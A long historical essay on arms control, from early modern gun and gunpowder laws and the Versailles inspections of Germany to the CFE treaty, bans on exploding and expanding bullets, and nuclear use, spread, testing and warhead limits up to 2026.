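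| Japan, 1945–1946 | Defeat and foreign occupation | Near-ban |

Japan's rulers responded to bandits in opposite ways in the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. In 1657 the shogunate was strong enough to hunt bandits itself. It restricted guns partly to keep them from unemployed samurai who might turn to crime, and in 1686 its men rounded up more than 200 brigands in the Kantō. By the 1860s it was nearly bankrupt and needed villagers to do the fighting. The important difference was whether the government could protect people without their help. Henry VIII needed that help in 1543, when he wanted more men who could shoot, and his exemption for the Scottish border suggests that he needed it there even in peacetime. The occupiers of Japan in 1945 had an army in the country and wanted no help from armed civilians.

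A democratic government can also be in that position. In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. They bought back about 650,000 guns and required owners to register the rest. Under the agreement, self-defence was not a valid reason for owning a gun, a rule that is much easier to justify where people trust the police to protect them. It is hard to say how many lives the law saved, because gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996.

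Security alone does not make people obey gun controls. England was at peace for much of the period in which its craftsmen ignored the income limit. That law excluded almost everyone, whatever they needed a gun for, and relied on fines to deter them. A Japanese farmer with boar in his fields could get a gun legally, which gave him a reason to register. His neighbours knew about the gun and could take it away. Where the legal route was too slow, as it often was by the eighteenth century, farmers bought hidden guns.

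## Gunpowder and artillery: who was controlled, and for how long?

A Japanese farmer could hide a gun at home, but a siege cannon weighed several tonnes and took a large team of horses to move. Rulers have therefore kept artillery from their subjects much more easily than handguns, but they have had less success limiting it among themselves.

### Saltpetre and sulphur in Song China

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while looking for substances that would prolong life, and a military manual of 1044 included recipes for it. In the 1060s and 1070s the Song dynasty, which had hostile states on its northern border, banned its subjects from selling saltpetre and sulphur to foreigners. These are two of gunpowder's three ingredients, and the third, charcoal, is available almost anywhere. The ban was an early attempt at non-proliferation, and like modern nuclear inspections it focused on materials.

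Song control of gunpowder lasted about half a century in the north. In 1127 the Jurchen, who had founded the rival Jin dynasty, captured the Song capital and much of northern China, along with craftsmen who knew how to make gunpowder weapons. A century later the Jin were using iron bombs against the Mongols. By the 1240s Arabic writers knew of saltpetre, which they called "Chinese snow", and in 1267 the English friar Roger Bacon described a gunpowder firecracker.

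The Chinese export ban may have delayed this spread, but nobody can say by how much. Saltpetre forms naturally in soil that contains dung and rotting matter, so people in most countries could make their own once they had learned to purify it, and the ban then made little difference. Uranium is easier to control, because knowing how to enrich it does not make the ore or the enrichment plant easier to hide.

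### How rulers took over the cannon

In fifteenth-century Europe, cannon began to break the stone walls behind which nobles and towns had defied their kings. A few nobles could afford some guns, but hardly any could afford the number needed to besiege a king's fortress, or the thick, low walls that could withstand a king's guns. Rulers could pay for both out of taxes, and their growing armies then helped them collect more.

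Legal controls often followed the use of force. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended a long religious war in France and let the Protestant minority keep about 150 fortified places. In 1626 Louis XIII ordered the demolition of fortresses not needed to defend the frontiers. His army starved the Protestant port of La Rochelle into surrender in 1628, and a peace settlement the next year took away the Protestants' remaining strongholds. Nobles who rebelled in the 1640s and 1650s still obtained artillery, mainly because some royal commanders and garrisons changed sides.

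In England, Parliament tried to control gunpowder as well. According to Hooper's *History of Explosives Legislation*, it lifted restrictions on making and importing gunpowder in 1641, then reversed itself in 1642, as civil war began, and banned moving gunpowder anywhere without a warrant from both Houses. That rule lasted until 1672. Unlike Henry VIII, who had relaxed his gun law in wartime, Parliament tightened control because its enemies were other Englishmen.

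The monopoly always had exceptions. Merchant ships carried cannon to fight off pirates, the East India Company had its own artillery until 1858, and private foundries made guns for governments. These owners and makers had the state's permission and worked mostly for its benefit. None of them was the kind of rival for power at home that rulers had wanted to prevent.

Private citizens still almost never own modern artillery, but armed groups do. In 1991 the Irish Republican Army fired home-made mortar bombs at the British prime minister's residence from a parked van. Islamic State captured howitzers from the Iraqi army in 2014, and Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon with tens of thousands of rockets. The mortars suggest that cost and bulk protected the state monopoly on artillery at least as much as the law did, since the monopoly can fail when a weapon is cheap and fits in a van. The rockets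 show that rivalry between states also weakens the monopoly, because one government may arm another's rebels. Even so, governments with effective police have kept heavy guns out of private hands for more than three centuries, far longer than any limit they have accepted for themselves.

### Germany's guns after 1918

Artillery caused about 75% of deaths in the First World War, according to *The Destruction of Heavy Weaponry after the Signing of the Treaty* (German History in Documents and Images). In the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, the victors therefore limited Germany's field army to 204 guns of 7.7 cm calibre and 84 howitzers of 10.5 cm. The army had ended the war with some 5,000 heavy guns and could now keep none in the field.

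The limit left Germany with just enough guns for a small army. The treaty, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919), allowed seven infantry divisions with nine batteries each and three cavalry divisions with three each. The limit therefore worked out to four guns for each of the 72 batteries. Germany could make weapons only in factories that the victors approved, and had to close every other establishment for making, storing or designing them.

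*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes the Allied inspections of Germany. About 400 Allied officers, with 1,000 support staff, could go anywhere in the country at any time, and they made 33,381 visits between 1919 and 1927. They paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons. But they arrived too late to count Germany's original stock, because the German army had already begun to scrap or move weapons without supervision. In 1920 the Allies found that Germany still had six times as much artillery as it was allowed. Germany complied with most of the terms only after the Allies threatened in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region.

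A War Office minister told the House of Commons that by July 1922 Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and barrels, and that all but 74 had been melted down or otherwise wrecked, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 July 1922 vol 156 cc352-3* (1922). The inspectors thought that only a "negligible number" might still be hidden, but Tanner reports that they found 600 hidden 105 mm barrels at one plant in Saxony. That is less than 2% of the number surrendered but about seven times the number of 105 mm howitzers Germany was allowed, so hiding even a small share of the old stock could be enough to break a limit that low.

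Knowledge of gun design was easier to hide than the guns themselves. The clearest account is the prosecution's opening speech at the 1947 trial of managers of the arms company Krupp, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947). The Allies had licensed Krupp to make only guns of more than 17 cm calibre. In January 1922 the company secretly agreed with the German defence ministry to help develop guns of 17 cm and below. Between 1925 and 1927 its designers worked in Berlin under the name of a fictitious firm, Koch and Kienzle. Krupp also licensed gun designs to the Swedish company Bofors, which took over Krupp's contracts with Holland and Denmark. Krupp's staff had free access to the Bofors works, and German officers watched test firings there. The Berlin office broke the Treaty of Versailles, while the Swedish arrangement was closer to circumvention, since it moved forbidden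 work to a country the treaty did not bind.

The prosecutors quoted Krupp's own records, which should be read with some caution. Krupp sent one of them to the German high command in 1940 to justify higher prices, so its managers had a reason to exaggerate how much they had sacrificed to preserve its gun-making. The judges dismissed the charges of conspiracy and crimes against peace for lack of evidence, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *NMT Case 10*. Krupp's artillery department also wrote that "not even the slightest deviation" from the rules was possible while the inspectors were in its works, an admission that is harder to explain as boasting. One senior employee lost his job for trying to save a good barrel by changing its number.

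The secret design work saved Germany time. Michigan Tech describes a heavy howitzer that combined a gun by Rheinmetall, another arms company, with a Krupp carriage. Work on it began in 1926. To hide the breach, the army called it the model 18, as if it dated from the war. It entered service in 1935. If the designers had started only when Hitler took power in 1933 and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in 1942, although a government rearming openly would probably have hurried them.

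Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles, which some writers cite as proof that a hostile state will cheat, but the Allies knew about much of the cheating. A five-month inspection in the mid-1920s found that Germany had met 95% of the terms and was breaking the rest. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was having forbidden weapons made in the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later.

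France and Britain no longer agreed on the purpose of the Versailles Treaty's limits on German arms. France wanted to keep Germany weak, while Britain wanted to bring it back into ordinary diplomacy. The 1925 Locarno agreements, in which Germany accepted its western borders, made another confrontation over guns look unattractive. Force had not worked well either. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, German officials refused to cooperate with inspections for almost two years. The treaty had also presented Germany's disarmament as the first step towards disarmament by all countries, but general disarmament never followed.

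The limits kept Germany short of heavy weapons for about a decade. Tanner doubts that the illegal training of the 1920s did much for the German army of the late 1930s and considers the secret research more serious. He also argues that the humiliation of foreign inspections eventually outweighed any gain in security. This claim is hard to test because Germans had many other reasons to resent the treaty.

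### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, avoided several of these problems. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated it and accepted equal limits. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 artillery pieces of 100 mm calibre or more between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty also capped tanks, other armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Both sides exchanged detailed figures on their forces and inspected each other's bases.

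| | Versailles | CFE |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery allowed | 288 field pieces for Germany | 20,000 pieces for each alliance |
| Terms | Imposed by the victors | Negotiated, with equal limits |
| Inspections | 1919–1927, in Germany only | From 1992 on both sides, until 2007 in Russia |
| Open breakdown | From about 1932 | 2007–2023 |

Governments got rid of tens of thousands of weapons. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives estimates from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the years counted, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* puts the total above 72,000. These figures cover all five kinds of weapon the treaty limited, not just artillery. They also overstate the treaty's effect, because the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union could no longer afford such a large army. Before signing, the Soviet Union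 had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

By the time the treaty came into force in November 1992, the political map it was based on had changed, because both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its special limits for zones at the northern and southern edges of Europe now restricted where Russia and Ukraine could put forces within their own territory. Russia was also fighting a war in Chechnya, inside one of these zones. In 1996 the members redrew the zones but kept the numerical limits.

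NATO then prepared to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact, so limits for two alliances no longer made sense. In 1999 the treaty's members agreed on a new version with a ceiling for each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO governments refused to until Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia never fully did. In December 2007 it suspended the treaty and stopped inspections and detailed reports. In 2011 NATO members stopped applying the treaty to Russia but kept applying it to the other members.

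Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It blamed NATO's expansion and the failure to ratify the new version. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty, since it would be "unsustainable" for them to obey it while Russia did not. The American suspension took effect on 7 December. Sullivan (2023) argued in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that Russia's withdrawal and its war had fundamentally changed the circumstances under which members had agreed to be bound. Poland suspended the treaty at once, but Germany did not do so until April 2024. Turkey still said the treaty's principles were needed.

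The treaty eroded in stages over sixteen years. Its members could not agree on Russia's place in Europe, and without that agreement they could not update the limits. Neither new technology nor undetected cheating was the main cause. Inspectors can count howitzers, and both sides had accepted close inspection for fifteen years. Graef nevertheless calls the treaty a great historical success, because it helped to demilitarise Europe after the Cold War. It made a large surprise attack in Europe harder in the 1990s, when few governments were planning one, but it placed no working limit on Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

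### Exploding and expanding bullets

Some much older rules about ammunition have done better. In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a soft target, such as a person. The Russian government did not want to use the bullet or face it, and invited other states to ban it. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the signatories renounced explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned that the aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that an ordinary bullet disables a soldier without making the wound worse than necessary.

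Aircraft made the weight limit obsolete. Pilots in the First World War fired small incendiary and exploding rounds at airships, and by the Second World War fighters routinely carried 20 mm cannon whose shells weighed well under the 400-gram limit. States accept this, but they have kept the purpose of the rule, which is that soldiers should not shoot people with bullets designed to explode inside the body. Some soldiers have still done so, including snipers on both sides of the Eastern Front.

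In 1899 delegates at The Hague also banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. British forces had used such bullets, made at Dum Dum near Calcutta, in colonial wars. Britain opposed the ban at first but accepted it in 1907. The United States never joined, though its soldiers have generally used fully jacketed rifle bullets, which do not expand in this way. The ban applies only to war. Police forces in many countries lawfully use expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit somebody else.

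The two rules have lasted for more than a century partly because armies gave up so little by following them, which fits the pattern that Scharre and Lamberth found. A later example is the ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Such fragments make wounds harder to treat but are no better at stopping a soldier.

The rules probably saved far fewer lives than one might expect from their age. The 1868 declaration banned only explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and almost every artillery shell weighed more. The shells that did most of the killing in the First World War were therefore lawful, unless they contained gas. States first agreed on a broad ban on a common type of explosive shell in 2008, in the treaty on cluster munitions, which several major military powers have not joined.

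### Powder works and the Explosives Act

Gunpowder also killed many people outside war, and British rules to prevent accidents grew stricter for two centuries. Hooper describes an act of 1719 that barred anyone in or near London from keeping more than 600 pounds of powder. Dealers responded by dividing their buildings into small compartments and keeping 600 pounds in each. In 1725 Parliament closed this loophole and cut the limit to 200 pounds.

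An act of 1772 regulated manufacture, for example by limiting the powder under each pair of millstones to 40 pounds. It exempted mills on the king's land, including the royal factory at Waltham Abbey. In 1860 Parliament required makers to fit lightning conductors to their powder stores, but the act was hard to enforce.

On 1 October 1864 two barges and a powder store blew up at Erith, on the Thames below London. People felt the explosion 50 miles away. An army engineer, Colonel Moody, then inspected other stores nearby and found one open and unattended beside a public path. A man walked past it smoking a pipe, and boys used to sell matches at the doors. Some factories were no better. The Royal Institution's *Causes of accidental explosions in the 19th century* quotes an account of an ammunition works in Birmingham where 53 women died in an explosion. They had cooked their dinners on open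 stoves in the powder sheds and shaken grains of powder from their aprons into the fire.

Another officer, Colonel Boxer, inspected mills and stores for the government and reported in 1865. He thought it unreasonable to expect firms to pay for extra precautions voluntarily. A careful firm would lose business to a careless one, much as a country that limits its weapons can lose to a rival that doesn't. But Parliament could make every firm pay for the same precautions, while no authority can impose the same restrictions on every state.

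Parliament did so only after another disaster. In October 1874 a barge carrying petroleum and five tons of gunpowder exploded on the Regent's Canal in London, killing the crew and destroying a bridge. Colonel Majendie, who investigated, had already recommended permanent inspectors. The resulting *Explosives Act 1875* required a licence to make or keep explosives. The Home Secretary licensed factories and large stores, and local authorities dealt with small ones, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Home Office, Explosives Inspectorate*. Under the Act, the Home Secretary also appointed the inspectors and could remove them, and the government rather than the industry paid them.

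The industry continued to grow. Munroe's *Notes on the Literature of Explosives* summarises the inspectors' report for 1890. In five years the number of factories had risen from 108 to 123 and the number of workers by 31%, to 9,820. There were 132 accidents in making and using explosives that year, slightly fewer than the previous decade's average of 138. They killed 44 people across the country, fewer than the single explosion at Birmingham had.

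That comparison is between an ordinary year and a single disastrous day, so it cannot show how many lives the act saved. We would need deaths per worker before and after 1875 to estimate that. Manufacturers were also changing their products and methods, and some of these changes would have made the work safer or more dangerous regardless of the law. But accidents did not rise in proportion to the workforce, which is what we would expect if inspection was helping.

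During the First World War, the government needed huge quantities of shells, so it had TNT purified at a works in Silvertown, a crowded part of east London, despite the company's doubts about the site. As with the exemption for the king's mills, the state was least careful when it wanted the explosives itself. The works exploded in January 1917 and killed 73 people.

Safety standards recovered in peacetime. The Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (May 1923) reported the first year without a fatal accident at any factory under the act, and only eleven people were injured. In the same year, illegal manufacture and work outside the act's scope killed 52 people and injured 373. Ministers have since replaced the 1875 rules, most recently in 2014, but Hooper writes that their basic principles remain in force.

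## Nuclear weapons: use, spread, testing and numbers

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority as much power over the world's dangerous nuclear work as Parliament had over Britain's gunpowder factories. The authority could have inspected any country, and no government could have vetoed punishment for a state that broke the rules.

The plan failed largely because the two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. The United States, which had the only bombs, offered to give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the details of inspection settled later. Stalin was also building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the deal needed far more inspection than the Soviet government would tolerate.

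Governments have since tried to control nuclear weapons in four separate ways, with different results:

| What is controlled | Main control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Fear of retaliation and a taboo | No use in war since 1945 |
| Spread | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Nine nuclear states, and one withdrawal from the treaty |
| Testing | Partial ban of 1963, then voluntary pauses | No confirmed nuclear explosion since 2017, but the US accuses China of secret tests |
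| Numbers | American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties since 1972 | No binding limits since February |

### Use

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people expected further nuclear attacks (Tannenwald, 2018, *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*). None followed, even though no nuclear state has joined a treaty that forbids such attacks outright.

The simplest explanation is deterrence, or fear of retaliation. Deterrence explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but it less easily explains why nuclear states have also held back from using nuclear weapons against countries that could not retaliate.

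The political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied that puzzle in the American wars against Japan and in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argued that after 1945 American leaders were increasingly influenced by a taboo, a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong whatever its military value. Some found it a nuisance. The minutes of a White House meeting in March 1953 record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

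Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the taboo partly to a worldwide protest movement and partly to Cold War power politics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* reports two more causes that Tannenwald identifies, pressure from states without nuclear weapons and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers. The taboo and deterrence therefore overlap as explanations, because fear of nuclear war helped make the weapons seem abhorrent.

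It is hard to tell from past wars how much the taboo adds:

| War | Who might have retaliated? | Other reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Korea, 1950–1953 | The Soviet Union, with a small arsenal | Few good targets and a limited stock of bombs |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965–1973 | The Soviet Union or China | Enemy forces scattered in jungle |
| Britain against Argentina, 1982 | Nobody | Britain won with ordinary weapons |
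| United States against Iraq, 1991 | Nobody with nuclear weapons | The American-led coalition won quickly |

Nuclear states did not need the bomb in the cases where retaliation was unlikely. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, had planners study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging a single division in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. Vietnam is better evidence for the taboo, because the United States accepted defeat there without using nuclear weapons, but North Vietnam was backed by two nuclear-armed states. A clear test would need a nuclear state that was suffering heavy losses, an enemy without nuclear protection, and a target whose destruction would end the war.

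In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked a representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical war in which Iran attacked an American warship and the United States invaded. Respondents could continue the ground war, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb a city to shock Iran into surrender, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, in which Sagan and Valentino defend the experiment, reports that 56% preferred the strike when the bomb was nuclear. In a separate group, who read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67% preferred it. When the nuclear death toll was raised to two million, about 60% still said they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it.

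Sagan and Valentino conclude that Americans have no strong taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. But the 11-point gap between the two groups suggests that about one in six of those who would accept the conventional strike would refuse the nuclear one, which is too few to change the majority view.

The survey is weaker evidence about presidents, who would have to answer for the dead and could not be sure that the strike would end the war. Research on the taboo has relied heavily on public surveys like this one, and IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, from a University of California institute, describes that research as getting bogged down in its methods. The result still matters to Tannenwald's argument, because if most voters would support a strike, the taboo depends on the beliefs of leaders and officials, and elections can replace those people.

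The war between the United States and Iran that began in 2026 has stayed conventional. It is a weak test of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, because American and Israeli forces had already shown that they could wreck Iran's known enrichment plants with ordinary bombs. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for eighty-one years, but we cannot say how much of this is due to morality and how much to fear or, as some historians of accidents and false alarms argue, luck.

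### Spread

In the 1960s some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within about twenty years, but today there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scharre and Lamberth count the limits on nuclear spread among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violators.

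The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 members. The treaty counts five members as nuclear states because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and all other members promise never to acquire one. In return, those other members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

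The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear members. Each government declares its nuclear material, reports what goes in and out of each plant, and gives the agency the plant's design. Inspectors then measure samples, compare the results with the accounts, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month.

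This system had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly visited places that governments had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while passing its inspections. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and collect more information. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal the next year, suspended the decision, and finally left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy. As with Germany's hidden guns in the 1920s, deciding how to respond to the violation was harder than finding it. Nobody was willing to fight a war over North Korea's plutonium, and neither sanctions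 nor a deal to freeze its reactor lasted.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It remains the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government expected to lose power. These changes probably influenced the decision to disarm more than the treaty did. But the treaty gave South Africa a way to prove it had disarmed, because IAEA inspectors could check its records and its stock of uranium.

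The NPT's effect is hard to measure for a similar reason. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and join, while the other ten stay out and five of them build one. Half the non-members then have the bomb and no member does, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join treaties in general, then compared countries with similar inclinations. NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the number of nuclear states, but it may not fully solve the problem, since a government can like treaties in general and still want a bomb.

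Alongside the treaty, American policy helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to build their own, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. If allies lose confidence in such promises, limiting the spread will depend more on the treaty.

### Iran and the treaty

Iran is now the treaty's hardest case. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits on enrichment and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, far above what power stations normally need and fairly close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

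On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran that morning, so the inspectors never went. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims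 to account for such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen Iran's stockpile for seventeen months.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. Iran cancelled them in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

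The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A deal in June stopped the fighting but collapsed within weeks, and in early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less often, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026). The war has not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran is storing enriched uranium. President Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal.

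In its November report the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the uranium Iran already had. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb.

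Iran is still a member of the NPT, but some of its politicians want to leave. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains. In Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, a senior lawmaker said that members of parliament have drafted withdrawal bills and could pass them quickly once the country's leaders decide.

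Those who want Iran to leave the treaty argue that membership did not protect it from attack. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian thinks leaving would be worse. In *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم*, he argues that rushing to build a bomb could bring more attacks before Iran had a working deterrent. If other governments conclude that inspected states get bombed while North Korea does not, the treaty will be harder to defend even if Iran stays in it.

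The NPT members' review conference in New York could not agree on Iran either, and it ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the draft for adoption.

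Negotiators had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight. The five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted passages included calls for a successor to the last American–Russian arms treaty and for human control over nuclear weapons.

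This was the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each conference broke down over one regional dispute. In 2015 the dispute was over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty survived. Its obligations do not lapse when a conference fails. It is more worrying that many non-nuclear members think the nuclear states have stopped keeping their side of the bargain.

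### Testing

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People feared the radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Underground tests remained legal, partly because the governments could not agree on inspections to detect them.

The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was a disappointment as a way to slow the arms race, but it worked very well as a public health measure because the three signatories stopped most of the fallout at once.

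The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature that year. It takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China, which have signed the treaty, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

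The ban has therefore never come into force, but countries have mostly followed it. The exceptions are India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The older nuclear powers had less to lose by stopping, since they had data from hundreds of earlier explosions and could maintain their weapons using computer models and laboratory experiments. A country with little test data, such as China, would gain more by resuming.

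In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused the Chinese army of hiding the tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. American officials date one test to 2020. China denies the charge and says it is keeping its promise not to test.

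The CTBT's monitoring stations cannot easily settle the matter. They were designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons anywhere in the world. They often detect smaller ones, but they might miss a test of a few hundred tons in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but the CTBT provides for such visits only once it is in force. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegations.

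American policy on testing is unclear. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the government to begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing for tests, while repeating that Russia would not test unless another power did. Neither country is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since. At the 2026 review conference American diplomats tried to remove support for the CTBT from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball, but joined Britain and France in calling for better ways to detect tests of any size. Each of the three big powers now says its restraint depends on the others, so a single confirmed test could lead all three to resume testing.

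### Numbers

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2025 it had 12,241, a fall of about 83%. Russia and the United States, which own about nine-tenths of the remaining warheads, made almost all of the cuts.

Their treaties account for only part of the fall. The Cold War was ending, and neither country needed so many weapons. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range warheads through parallel announcements, without a treaty or any inspections. The main treaties covered long-range weapons ready for use, or the missiles that carried them, and left warheads in storage alone:

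| Agreement | Limit for each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No additional long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | Replaced in 2011 |
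| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

SALT I failed to stop the number of warheads from rising because it froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both sides circumvented the freeze, without breaking the agreement, by putting several warheads on each missile. Later treaties counted warheads as well.

New START had thorough verification. The United States and Russia exchanged data regularly and made eighteen inspection visits a year (CFR, *Nukes Without Limits?*, 2026). Negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped sharing data.

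The limits held up better than the inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites US government findings that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale after 2023, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead cap during 2024. The Americans could judge this from satellites and other intelligence. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states can do without inspectors if they can see enough from outside. Cost may have mattered as much, because both countries had planned their new missiles and submarines around the treaty's limits.

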